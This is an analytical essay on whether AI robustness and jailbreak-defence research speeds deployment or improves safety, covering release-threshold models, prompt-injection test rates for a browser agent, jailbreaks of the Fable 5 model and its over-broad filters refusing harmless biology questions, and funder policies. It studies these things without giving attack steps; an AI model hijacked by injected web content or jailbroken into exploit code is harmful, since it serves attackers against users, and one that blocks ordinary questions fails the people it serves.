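Critch gave robustness to distribution shift a score of 1 out of 10, based on the best-known version of the argument. Critch described the area as avoiding risks when a system's surroundings change, such as from testing to deployment or from a controlled deployment to an uncontrolled one. The description does not mention attackers, and adversarial robustness is not among the ten areas in Critch's table. The score is therefore not evidence against research on jailbreaks, although the reasoning behind it may still apply.

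A low score also doesn't mean that Critch considers the research harmful. Critch told a commenter that the claim was only that the research does little directly for humanity's long-term fate, and denied wanting people to fear it for speeding up AI. Critch thought the field would be more useful if it studied the institutions and other AI systems that surround a model, and praised Thomas Dietterich's 2018 paper on robust AI and robust human organizations for moving in that direction.

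This follows from Critch's view, stated in the same discussion, that the largest share of existential risk comes from problems other than single systems with the wrong goals, such as many AI systems interacting in ways that society can't follow. Making each system reliable does not remove that danger, and deploying the systems sooner leaves governments less time to deal with it.

Critch applies the same reasoning to alignment. Critch also gave preference learning, which includes training chatbots on human feedback, 1 out of 10, and wrote that progress in alignment speeds up the deployment of powerful systems and leaves less time to agree on treaties. Anyone who calls robustness capabilities research because it leads to earlier deployment would have to say the same of much alignment research, since a chatbot that does what its user wants is at least as easy to sell as one that copes with unusual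 questions.

### Two rules for deciding when to release

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, questioned Critch's reasoning in the comments. Critch seemed to assume that a company releases a system when its reliability reaches a fixed level. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, such as by waiting until the sum of reliability and speed reaches some total. Critch confirmed making this assumption and argued that reliability dominates these decisions so strongly that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct.

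To compare the two rules, let reliability start at $R_0$ and grow by $r$ points a year, and let speed start at $S_0$ and grow by $s$. If the company waits for reliability to reach $X$, it releases after

$$t = \frac{X - R_0}{r}$$

years, and reliability at release is always $X$. If it waits for the sum to reach $Y$, it releases after

$$t = \frac{Y - R_0 - S_0}{r + s}$$

years, and reliability at release is $R_0 + rt$. Faster growth in reliability then brings the date forward, but it also makes reliability a larger part of the total.

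Suppose reliability and speed both start at 6 on an arbitrary scale and grow by 1 point a year, and research raises reliability's growth to 1.25 points a year. The last row of the table adds a third rule, under which the company waits to deploy until reliability and speed are each good enough.

| Release rule | Release without the research | Release with it | Reliability at release without it | Reliability at release with it |
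|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 10 | 4.0 years | 3.2 years | 10 | 10 |
| Reliability plus speed reaches 20 | 4.0 years | 3.56 years | 10 | 10.44 |
| Reliability and speed each reach 10 | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 10 | 11 |

Under Critch's rule, the research changes only the release date. Under Christiano's, the company releases about five months earlier, with a system that is more reliable but slightly slower than it would have been (a speed of 9.56 instead of 10). Under the third rule, the research doesn't affect the date, because the company is still waiting for speed. The same research can therefore purely accelerate deployment or purely improve safety, depending on what else is holding up the launch.

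Critch and Christiano may disagree mainly about how much weight companies give reliability when deciding to release. Suppose the company releases when a weighted average of reliability and speed reaches 10. Equal weights give Christiano's rule, and a weight of 100 percent on reliability gives Critch's. With a weight of 90 percent on reliability, the research moves the release to 3.27 years and raises reliability only to 10.08, so Critch's simplification is nearly right if reliability matters that much to companies.

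The analysis so far considers only launch day, but systems usually keep improving afterwards. Even under Critch's rule, if reliability keeps growing at the same rates, the system reaches 11 points by year 4 with the research and 10 without it. The drawback is 0.8 extra years of use. For a loan agent, the lower error rate in later years could easily make up for that extra use, but for a system that might cause an irreversible catastrophe soon after launch, later improvements would come too late.

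The threshold may also depend on the research. Critch argues in the same essay that a company can more easily dismiss a demand from the public or regulators as unreasonable while nobody knows how to meet it. Once researchers have shown that a technique works, that excuse is weaker. Critch makes this point about areas such as fairness, but it seems to apply to robustness too. If the research persuaded regulators to raise the required reliability from 10 to 10.5, the company would release a more reliable system after 3.6 years, still sooner than without the research. If they raised it to 11, the research would not bring the release forward.

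Christiano also disagreed with Critch about how much robustness research could achieve. He described the field's basic problem as ensuring that a system keeps some property that developers can test for only during training. Many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behavior that developers would have recognized as bad had they seen it in training. On that view, solving the problem would prevent a large share of the harm, which could justify getting some systems a few months earlier.

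### How much acceleration is worth accepting

In a later online discussion, Christiano, the critic who told Hendrycks that any robustness work that succeeds in practice makes AI products more valuable, argued with him about how much safety work can acceptably improve capabilities. Christiano was arguing against people who wanted to avoid safety work that improves capabilities, not against robustness research. He thought they would be giving up realistic ways to make AI safer in return for small delays.

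Hendrycks agreed that the underlying goal is to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, but didn't trust researchers to weigh the two case by case. His reasons were that the effects are uncertain, companies compete, and people who want to build a more powerful system can easily convince themselves that it would help safety. As a working rule, he therefore wanted safety researchers to aim for minimal capabilities externalities. His example was InstructGPT, a model that an OpenAI alignment team trained on human feedback. By his account, that work made ChatGPT arrive much earlier, which pushed Google to compete harder and drew billions of dollars into AI.

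Christiano preferred to compare projects by

$$\text{safety progress} - X \times \text{acceleration}$$

where $X$ is the amount of safety progress worth giving up to avoid one unit of acceleration. Suppose one project produces 1 unit of safety and no acceleration, while another produces 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration. The rule of minimal externalities favors the first project. Christiano's formula favors the second as long as $X$ is below 9.

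Christiano also estimated that if 10 percent of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent. Even adding 10 percent more people to work directly on capabilities might speed it up by only about 3 percent, because researchers get in each other's way and progress depends heavily on computing power. If some dangerous ability were ten years away, a 1 percent speedup would bring it forward by about five weeks, and a 3 percent speedup by three and a half months.

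Christiano called this a rough argument and said people should look at the facts of each case. ChatGPT shows why, since one product can attract money out of proportion to its share of the research. He answered that critics should object when a company releases a product in a way that generates hype, not when safety research makes the product possible. Anthropic, for instance, had earlier trained a very similar chatbot and used it for research without publicizing it. That is a fair way to assign blame, but a researcher who gives a company a method usually has no say in how it launches the product.

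Hendrycks accepted that safety has commercial value and that people are more likely to deploy systems they consider safe. He thought this effect was very small compared with that of working directly on capabilities, and warned that worrying about every indirect effect would rule out even talking about extreme risks, since that also draws attention to AI. His distinction between commercial value and general capabilities also shows that the two disputes differ, since Christiano's 1 percent is about how fast AI becomes more capable and Critch's concern is how soon companies put a given system to use. A filter that makes no model more intelligent could bring a launch forward by a year while barely changing how fast AI becomes more capable.

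### A browser agent and prompt injection

Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, is a good test because the company has linked its launch decisions to robustness. The agent reads web pages, clicks links and fills in forms using accounts its user has logged in to, so an attacker can try to take it over through a web page. Anthropic calls this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, one of the most significant security challenges for such agents.

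Anthropic began with a pilot in August 2025. According to Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, the company ran 123 test cases on the agent in a mode that let it act without human approval. Attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time before Anthropic added defenses and 11.2 percent afterward. Willison called 11.2 percent a catastrophic failure rate and doubted that releasing such agents at all without complete protection was a good idea. Anthropic didn't recommend the mode it tested. By default, users chose which sites the agent could visit and confirmed certain actions.

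Access widened as the defenses improved, as Critch would predict. Anthropic said that better robustness had informed its decision to open the agent to everyone on its Max subscription plan. In 2026, Anthropic said in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* that its defenses against prompt injection gave it the confidence for a general release.

But robustness also kept rising. Anthropic later reported on a help page that attacks succeeded less than 0.08 percent of the time with Claude Opus 4.8 on internal tests that combine attacks known to work. If these tests were as hard as the pilot's, attacks would be at least 140 times less likely to succeed, and the agent would have to face at least 140 times as many for the number of successes to return to its old level. The tests probably differ, though, so the real improvement could be much smaller or larger. The sequence doesn't fit a single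 fixed threshold very well, but each stage of the release may have had its own.

The company has also used some of the improvement to reduce human supervision. One version of the interface now approves actions automatically by default, while another automated check looks for unsafe ones. If people in the pilot caught nine of every ten attacks that got past the defenses, the effective attack success rate was 1.12 percent. Replacing those people with an agent at 0.08 percent would then be a 14-fold improvement instead of a 140-fold one. Waymo similarly removed the human driver once its cars were reliable enough.

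### Claude Fable 5

The stakes were higher in the June 2026 release of Claude Fable 5, because the main danger was that criminals would use the model. In April, Anthropic had decided not to make an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because it was so much more capable than its predecessors. Willison quotes the company as saying that it needed to make progress on safeguards before a wide release and would first try new ones on a less dangerous model. Before the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic also said it would need "highly robust safeguards" that, as far as it knew, no AI developer had yet built.

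On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards it described as "robust enough for a general release". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in the month before the launch, the company had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem.

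This strongly supports the critics. The model was ready before its safeguards, so work on the safeguards probably determined the release date, and finishing them gave millions of people access to a more powerful model. It also extends Critch's argument to adversarial robustness, which Critch's score left out. The company had a commercial reason to hurry too, since Axios reports that Fable 5 costs twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models.

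But Anthropic met its standard partly by making the model less useful. A stricter filter catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and said it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for much better filters would have delayed the launch by "weeks or months".

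So the decision only partly fits each of the original rules. Anthropic seems to have set a minimum level of protection, as in Critch's rule, but it could reach that level early by giving up another quality, which is closer to Christiano's. In August, it used further progress on the filters to recover some of that quality. The new biology filter sent about 85 percent fewer requests to a weaker model. For example, if the original filter had to block 20 percent of harmless biology questions to catch nearly all the dangerous ones, the new filter would block 3 percent and catch about as many. This research mostly made the product more useful, at roughly the same level of protection.

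The update to Fable 5's filter made the existing protection easier to keep, though a critic could reasonably call the update product development. If the model had kept refusing questions about blood tests, users would have been tempted by less protected models, and annoyed customers might have pressured the company into weakening the filter instead of improving it.

### Known weaknesses and outside pressure

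Anthropic released Fable 5 knowing that its safeguards were imperfect. Outside testers in a bounty program had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but Anthropic disclosed at launch that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one during brief testing. The company thought preventing every jailbreak was probably impossible. It aimed to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it could detect them before anyone used them widely, and it began keeping all customer traffic for 30 days to help detect them.

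A release like this doesn't refute Critch's rule, because a fixed threshold can be well below perfection. Releasing a system that fell below a standard the company had already set would count against the rule. But "highly robust" is too vague for outsiders to check. They can't tell whether Anthropic's safeguards improved enough to meet the standard between April and June, or whether the company also lowered the standard because it wanted to launch.

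Three days after the launch, Anthropic withdrew the model because of US government restrictions. The Amazon researchers' jailbreak had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new, and the government had in effect set a stricter standard than Anthropic's own. Anthropic met that standard by adding another filter, which Poireault reports also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

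The episode shows that the threshold for deployment can rise after launch, and that robustness research then helps a company return to the market. The re-released version was harder to exploit with at least one technique, so the research both sped up the return and improved safety. The safety gain may have been small, since the original technique exposed so little.

Companies also differ too much for a single industry-wide threshold to explain their decisions. In the tests by Timm and colleagues that July, universal jailbreaks were far cheaper to find for Grok 4.5 than for Fable 5, yet both models were on sale. Better safeguards would hardly change the launch date of a company with a low threshold, since it isn't waiting for them. If such a company adopted a cheap new filter anyway, its next model would be safer at release but wouldn't come out any sooner. Robustness research might therefore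 speed up releases most at cautious companies and improve safety at release more at careless ones, provided the careless ones use it.

### Evidence that would separate the two rules

Researchers could test the rules with a record of how hard each model was to attack on the day of its release. Attackers would need the same budget every time and the freedom to adapt to each model, because developers can train against a fixed set of attacks. If one company's models stayed about equally hard to attack while methods improved, Critch's rule would look right. A steady rise in difficulty would favor Christiano's, unless a new regulation or a more dangerous kind of model had raised the company's threshold.

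A sudden advance would be more informative than a slow trend. When Anthropic made its filters much cheaper to run, only some companies could use the method. The advance mostly sped up deployment if those companies then released models sooner at the same level of protection, and mostly improved safety if their release dates didn't change but their models became harder to attack. They might also have blocked fewer harmless requests, as Anthropic did in August, so a study that tracked only release dates and attacks would miss part of the effect.

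Launch dates are a noisy measure, however. In the worked example, the launch dates under the two rules differ by only about four months, and a shortage of chips could easily delay a launch by that much. Researchers would need dozens of launches to see the difference, and few companies have released that many comparable systems.

Companies' internal records could settle the matter faster. A company usually has a list of requirements for a launch, and it could record when the system first met each one. If the safeguards were regularly the last requirement met, better robustness research would have brought those launches forward. If the company was still waiting for lower costs or more computing capacity after the safeguards had passed, extra robustness would have made the system safer without changing the launch date. A company could publish these dates a year later without revealing how its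 safeguards work. It could also publish its safeguard standard, as a number, before it knows whether the next model will meet it.

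## What one more safety-motivated researcher adds

A field can count as safety research and still be a poor choice for someone who wants to make AI safer. O'Gara argued in 2023 that adversarial robustness is part of AI safety because it helps prevent misuse, but deliberately did not claim that it was the best option for any particular person. Whether work counts as safety research depends on what it does, while a career choice also depends on how many people already do that work and how much difference one more would make.

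### How crowded the field is

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher and co-author of the 2021 agenda, kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples. It had 13,697 entries when it stopped growing in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group there has continued the list with a classifier trained on Carlini's entries, and by September 1, 2026, it had added 2,806 papers, about eight a day. The total of about 16,500 combines two selection methods, and the classifier accepts papers with a score as low as 40 percent, so some of the new entries may be marginal.

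Many of these papers have little to do with the dangers that worry safety researchers. The August 2026 entries include papers on clothing that hides its wearer from person detectors and on attacks on chest X-ray images, as well as papers on defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Someone who wants to keep terrorists from misusing chatbots would be joining a much smaller group than one would expect from the total.

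It helps to set Critch's neglect scores for robustness to distribution shift beside those for other areas (10 is most neglected):

| Research area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to distribution shift | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability (understanding how models work inside) | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | 9 | 8 | 7 |

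Critch expected all of these areas to become less neglected, so the low forecast for robustness is not unusual. But Critch also rated interpretability and accountability 8 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety, compared with 1 for robustness. A newcomer who trusted these scores in 2020 would have chosen either of those areas over robustness. Critch thought robustness had been somewhat neglected within reinforcement learning, and partly credited the growth of AI safety with changing that.

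In the Pragmatic AI Safety series, Hendrycks and his co-author again rated adversarial robustness high for importance, medium for tractability and low for neglect. They gave the same importance and tractability ratings to research on honest AI and on "power-averseness" (training models not to gain more power than they need), but rated both areas highly neglected. Only a handful of people were working on power-averseness in 2022. By these ratings, one more researcher could do more good in either area than in adversarial robustness.

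### An example with diminishing returns

Suppose that progress on a problem grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, $N$, so that $P = k \ln N$. If $m$ more people join, they add

$$\Delta P = k \ln\left(1 + \frac{m}{N}\right)$$

This is only an illustration of diminishing returns, in which each doubling of a field adds the same amount of progress. With $k = 1$, ten newcomers add very different amounts to groups of different sizes:

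| Group they join | Researchers before | Researchers after | Added progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large field | 1,000 | 1,010 | 0.01 |
| A small field | 20 | 30 | 0.41 |
| The 30 people in the large field who study the relevant threat | 30 | 40 | 0.29 |

The large field would need 500 more people to gain as much as the small field gains from ten. Ten people would do equal good in either field only if progress in the large one were worth about 41 times as much. But if only 30 of the large field's 1,000 researchers work on the threat that matters, such as well-funded attacks on leading language models, ten people who join those 30 add nearly 30 times as much as they would if all 1,000 worked on it. In this example, choosing the right problem within robustness closes most of the gap between the two fields.

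The example assumes that all researchers are equally productive, that $k$ is the same everywhere and that groups learn nothing from each other. If a tenth of what the other 970 people do is useful to the 30, the group effectively has 127 members, and ten more add only 0.08. The result also depends on how narrowly the group is defined. If a problem is so narrow that only two people study it, ten more add 1.79, but solving it may be worth very little.

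A field may also be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it, which would make $k$ close to zero. A newcomer to a crowded field at least has working methods to learn. The formula also breaks down for the first researcher in a field, because it gives that person an infinite effect.

Researchers differ in their incentives as well as their productivity. Carlini pointed out in *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving?* (2020) that someone who has spent six months on a defense has no reason to try seriously to break it, because a broken defense is hard to publish. Ten more people with that incentive could add ten weak defenses that somebody else has to test. One person who cares more about whether a defense works than about publishing it might contribute more than all ten, which is the best reason to think a researcher's motivation matters here.

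AI systems can already do some of the testing. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini et al., 2025) measured how often language models could break published defenses without help. Claude Opus 4 broke 30 percent of them, compared with 13 percent for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and leading models have improved a great deal since. If AI agents did the work of 100 researchers in each of the two fields in the table, ten more people would add 0.08 to the small field and 0.009 to the large one. The small field's advantage would fall from about 41-fold to 9-fold.

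### Who does the work now

Companies now employ many of the people who work on protecting language models. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists a robustness team at OpenAI, a team at Google DeepMind that works on refusals and resistance to jailbreaks, and groups at Anthropic for safeguards and for red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). On the review's page *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025), Arb Research estimates that more than 100 people work full-time on filters, monitors and similar defenses, and most of the researchers named there work at companies. For methods that remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, it estimates only 10 to 50 people. These figures are rough because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry.

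Many people also work on testing. The review's page on evaluations, *Evals* (2025), lists 57 papers that attack current models to see how they behave, more than in any other category. It lists only seven on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while pretending to cooperate, and three on whether models can copy themselves. In the talk *Safeguards in 2025+*, the head of the safeguards team at the UK government's AI Security Institute said that the team, like many others, spent much of 2024 trying to extract harmful information through jailbreaks.

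These companies have the resources to do much more. Arb Research puts safety staff below 5 percent of the workforce at each of the five companies it compares. Companies can also add people quickly when a launch depends on it, as Anthropic did before releasing Fable 5.

A person who joins such a team may therefore change less than her own output suggests. If the runner-up for her job would have been 90 percent as productive, her effect is a tenth of her output, plus whatever good the runner-up does elsewhere. Her effect is larger if the company would have left the position empty, or if she argues for a stricter release standard than the runner-up would have.

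### The case for joining anyway

Hendrycks and his co-author considered some parts of adversarial robustness neglected in 2022. Few researchers studied attacks developers had not anticipated, or attackers with large budgets. Academics rarely studied large systems because they lacked the computing power. Companies have since worked hard to defend large models, but defending against attacks nobody has thought of is still difficult. A company preparing for a launch also has more reason to defend against the attacks its testers have already found.

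More researchers alone can't make up for a shortage of computing power. Gleave said in 2024 that adversarial training for language models looked fairly tractable and that somebody should try it with more computing power than a nonprofit like FAR.AI could get. A researcher who wants to do this probably has to work for a large developer or persuade one to share its computers. Testing models from outside takes far less computing power, and FAR.AI tested four leading models this way in 2026.

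O'Gara argued for joining robustness research because he expected AI safety to grow to 10,000 people by the end of the decade, and worried that its few favored directions, mainly interpretability and scalable oversight, could not absorb them all. A topic that an organization with a dozen researchers would not choose could still be worth studying in a field of that size. O'Gara also thought that safety researchers could do good by drawing others into robustness and steering them toward more useful problems. If one researcher's paper persuades 50 other robustness researchers to switch from studying tiny changes to images to studying realistic attacks, it could matter more than anything she does alone.

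But the field is growing more slowly than O'Gara expected. Organizations focused on AI safety had roughly 600 technical staff in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. If that number keeps doubling every three years, it will be below 2,000 in 2030, although it excludes many academics and others who work on safety elsewhere. O'Gara's upper limit for robustness, 5 or 10 percent of safety-focused research, would be 30 to 60 of the 600. Arb Research estimates that more than 100 people already work on safeguards alone. The two counts cover different groups, so robustness may still be within O'Gara's limit, but they weaken the argument that robustness needs more people because other areas of safety can't absorb them.

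### Whether more effort will pay off

The many papers on this problem have not solved it. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini et al. (2025) warn that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress. They point out that researchers still can't make image classifiers reliably withstand tiny changes to pixels, even though that problem has an exact limit on the attack and a clear definition of failure.

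With language models, people disagree about which answers are harmful, and an attacker can write anything. Human experts still found better attacks than automated searches did, so developers could not simply generate the worst attacks and train against them. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If a defense uses the same judge to block answers, it will get a perfect score even if the judge regularly approves instructions for making a bomb. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

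Schwinn and colleagues explain why a common check on tests of defenses doesn't work for language models. An attacker who can change an image without limit can always fool a classifier, such as by swapping a cat picture for a dog picture. So if an image classifier's defense seems to withstand unlimited changes, the test must be faulty. But automated attacks on language models often fail even without limits, so a low success rate may only mean that the attack was weak. Schwinn and colleagues argue that evaluators should measure different harms separately and that academics should work more on open models, where others can repeat the tests.

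Newer models are harder to attack, and Rando and colleagues accept that the field may be making progress against typical attacks. But they say it has barely improved protection against the worst ones. Skilled teams have beaten the best safeguards of 2026, which supports their view. Those safeguards hold off amateurs, though, so the warning about a wasted decade looks too pessimistic about amateur attacks.

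Rando and colleagues recommend that each paper either expose a real security problem or try to improve scientific understanding, and say which it is doing. They do not tell people to leave the field. For scientific understanding, they prefer narrow problems with exact definitions, because researchers can tell whether they have made progress. This makes such problems attractive to a student, but she would also need to explain why solving one would help with the attacks that matter.

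### Whether users need robust models

Even successful research may have few users. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, conclude that most companies are better off without robust models. Let $A$ be an ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks and $z$ the accuracy a company gives up by choosing a robust model. If every error costs the same, and every attack fools the ordinary model but gives the robust one no extra trouble, the robust model is worthwhile only when

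$$z < pA$$

If the company's model is 95 percent accurate and attacks make up 1 percent of inputs, the company should give up less than 0.95 points of accuracy for robustness, even before it pays for the extra training. Most of the robust image classifiers in Bunzel's comparison lost far more than that.

Raff and colleagues also find that easier remedies often exist. Criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to fool a tax office's facial recognition system, and obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices. The survey recommends that such an office register people in person and give each person a cryptographic key. This would make the fraud much harder even if the face recognizer were no more robust. A safety researcher who helped the office set that up might prevent more harm than one who spent five years making the recognizer more robust.

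Raff and colleagues still defend research on attacks as basic science, since it helps explain what models learn and why small changes to an input can mislead them. They also make exceptions for governments, banks and successful suppliers whose models other companies build into their products. The developers of leading language models belong in the last group. The survey is therefore a weak reason to avoid work on the safeguards of a model that thousands of companies use, though it is a good reason not to spend a career hardening a retailer's image classifier.

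## How funders and government agencies have classified the work

Two US agencies have treated research on defending AI against attackers in nearly opposite ways. In 2019, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced a four-year program on the subject. In 2023, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, invited proposals on safe AI but excluded work on stopping attackers.

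### The NSF and DARPA programs

NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, covered any system with a machine learning component, such as a self-driving car. However, NSF wrote that "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope". It also excluded projects that increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. This second exclusion is close to Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard, under which safety has to improve by more than it would have by default.

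NSF listed robustness, resilience to tail risks and safe generalization to unfamiliar domains among the kinds of safety it would fund. It wrote that a fixed test set gives only limited assurance about how a system will behave in unprecedented conditions. Applicants had to define safety precisely for their system, name the conditions under which it would hold, and check the result in simulations or prototypes. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports on a workshop for researchers in the program and others in the field. Participants called for learning algorithms with safety as a main design goal, where the traditional goal had been accuracy.

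NSF ran the program with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has long funded research on extreme risks from AI, and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. They planned to spend $20 million over two years.

NSF gave no reason in the call for leaving out adversaries. It already had a cybersecurity program, so it may have wanted to avoid overlap. It has also funded work on adversarial robustness through other grants. Kong's *Security Foundations of Safe Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a project funded by CAREER, NSF's grant for early-career faculty, to protect safe-learning systems from attacks during training and use. An NSF award summarized on the grants site FindGrants covers defenses against both adversaries and shifts in data. The exclusion therefore shows how NSF classified adversarial robustness, but it is weak evidence of how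 much NSF valued it.

In its 2019 announcement, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, DARPA asked for research to "significantly improve the robustness of machine learning systems to adversarial attacks". It refused to fund defenses designed for only one attack, because researchers kept beating such defenses with new attacks. Teams had to protect image models and also work on audio or video. The attacks included poisoned training data and stickers on street signs. DARPA also wanted systems to withstand the disturbances of ordinary operation, but most of the program concerned deliberate deception.

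DARPA and Intel described GARD differently. At the launch, DARPA (2019) called deception attacks an "acute safety challenge" and gave the example of a car that reads an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Intel, which led one of the teams with the Georgia Institute of Technology, presented the work as cybersecurity. The results fit either description. According to DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*, the teams produced a platform for testing defenses, a toolbox for developers and a collection of images for studying physical attacks on object detectors. These tools help people find and fix weaknesses, and none of them makes a model more capable by itself.

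A funder can address accidents and attacks together. One week after NSF published its call, Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency opened a five-year program called "Robust and Secure Machine Learning" to make AI both more reliable and harder to manipulate (Cyberagentur, 2023).

### Funders concerned with extreme risks

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on extreme risks, nearly reverses NSF's choice. Its *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* does not automatically count preventing collisions between autonomous vehicles or increasing the general competence of AI systems as existential safety research. It does count research on cybersecurity threats to "the integrity of advanced AI technology", but it is unclear whether that phrase covers jailbreaks or only theft and tampering.

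Work on cars can still qualify if researchers do it "as part of a coherent plan" for applying the results to existential risk. An engineer who improves a car's vision in fog would have to explain how the method carries over to systems that could cause an existential catastrophe. This requirement is stricter than asking about the researcher's aim, since someone can sincerely want to prevent extinction without having such a plan.

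Open Philanthropy co-funded the NSF program that excluded adversaries. Two years later, it released *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which offered about $40 million for 21 research areas in five groups, with adversarial machine learning listed first. Open Philanthropy starred its favorite areas, including four of the five adversarial ones.

In its *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for applicants, Open Philanthropy said it was "more interested in safety" than in security when it came to jailbreaks. It treated violations that arise when nobody is trying to cause them as a safety problem, and violations that an adversary can cause as a security problem. It wanted researchers to attack models mainly because a successful attack shows how poorly developers can instill a rule. It preferred attacks that used inputs that might come up by accident, so even the adversarial research it sought was partly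 about the long tail.

The guide also ruled out many ordinary reliability problems. Researchers looking for harmful inputs had to find cases where a model competently pursues a forbidden goal, not cases where it misunderstands or invents facts. Open Philanthropy expected "incompetent failures to resolve over time" as developers make models more capable. The guide cites similar advice from Redwood Research, based on its injury classifier. A starred area on alternatives to adversarial training excluded filters and monitors, because the funder wanted models that never try to break the rules. Another starred area was estimating the probability of misbehavior too rare to find by random sampling.

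*Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) for people to found AI safety initiatives, asks for work on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Someone proposing better jailbreak filters for a large company's chatbot would have trouble arguing that no one owns that problem. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a description of a training placement with the funder's technical team, says the work includes assessing how important, neglected and tractable possible grants are.

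The filter against weapons advice did well on nearly every test of safety research, but it would be ineligible for funding under *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), a program of the philanthropic research funder Schmidt Sciences. The program covers behavior under distribution shift and failures so rare that they may never appear in a test. It explicitly excludes "model safeguards", with Anthropic's type of classifier as an example, as well as near-term product engineering and jailbreak discovery "without connection to fundamental science of robustness".

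The exclusion doesn't show that Schmidt Sciences considers filters unrelated to safety, because the same list excludes projects only about interpretability, for which it has a separate program. Schmidt Sciences doesn't explain why it excludes safeguards, but companies already spend heavily on them, and a funder with limited money could reasonably leave that work to those companies. Its call requires a plausible argument that a project would meaningfully reduce risks from frontier AI, but also lists "enabling their trustworthy deployment" as part of the program's purpose. Schmidt Sciences evidently does not disqualify a project for helping deployment.

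AI companies also fund outside safety research, and some of it involves making models better at particular tasks. Thinking Machines, an AI company, offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety work on models with public weights (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). One project it suggests is making a model better at defending computer systems while minimizing any improvement at attacking them. Hendrycks and Mazeika would ask whether the defensive training also makes the model better at programming in general.

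### AI Forge

In 2026, NSF joined DARPA in a program whose three main subjects are adversarial robustness, interpretability, and AI control (methods for keeping AI systems within human intentions). The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan had called for such a program. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, welcomed the proposal and wanted it to include more security and reliability research that industry neglects.

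DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) defines adversarial robustness as a system's ability to keep "its integrity and intended performance" when a thinking adversary attacks it, which covers task skills as well as safeguards. DARPA places the subject under secure AI "for contested environments", and methods for estimating rare catastrophic failures under AI control. The two subjects are hard to separate in one of the program's challenges, which concerns systems that keep learning from new data. Researchers have to study both distribution shift and attacks to find ways of telling a harmless change in the data from an enemy's attempt to corrupt the system.

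Both sides of the dispute over robustness can cite this program. DARPA says the problems it has chosen lack an immediate commercial payoff, which leaves them "underfunded and under-explored". That supports the claim that industry will not provide enough robustness on its own, at least for military needs. But DARPA also hypothesizes on its *AI Forge* web page that research in these areas can speed up AI adoption by companies and federal agencies. Critch worried about this effect, which DARPA treats as one of the reasons to fund the work.

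Erwin Gianchandani, a senior NSF official, said the program would "propel advancements in AI capabilities" for national security (NSF, 2026). He may have meant what the country can do with AI rather than the general abilities of models, so the remark is weak evidence that NSF classifies robustness as capabilities research. It does show that an agency can promote the same research for both security and capability without seeing a conflict.

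### Standards and laws

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) doesn't divide research into safety and capabilities. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework lists characteristics of a trustworthy system, including "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate entries. A safe system doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. Security includes withstanding and recovering from attacks. NIST discusses robustness mainly under a third entry, "valid and reliable", where it means working properly in a wide range of circumstances. But NIST adds that a robust system should also limit harm to people in unexpected settings, so the definition covers both performance and harm reduction.

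NIST also publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, updated in 2025, that sorts attacks by features such as the attacker's goal, knowledge and access. For generative AI, the goals include making a system unavailable, corrupting its outputs, extracting private information and getting around restrictions on misuse. Misuse attacks correspond to jailbreaks, so defending against them means protecting a safeguard. A defense against corrupted outputs may simply help the system do its job. The taxonomy helps describe a project precisely, but it covers only deliberate attacks, not accidental failures such as missing a stop sign behind a branch.

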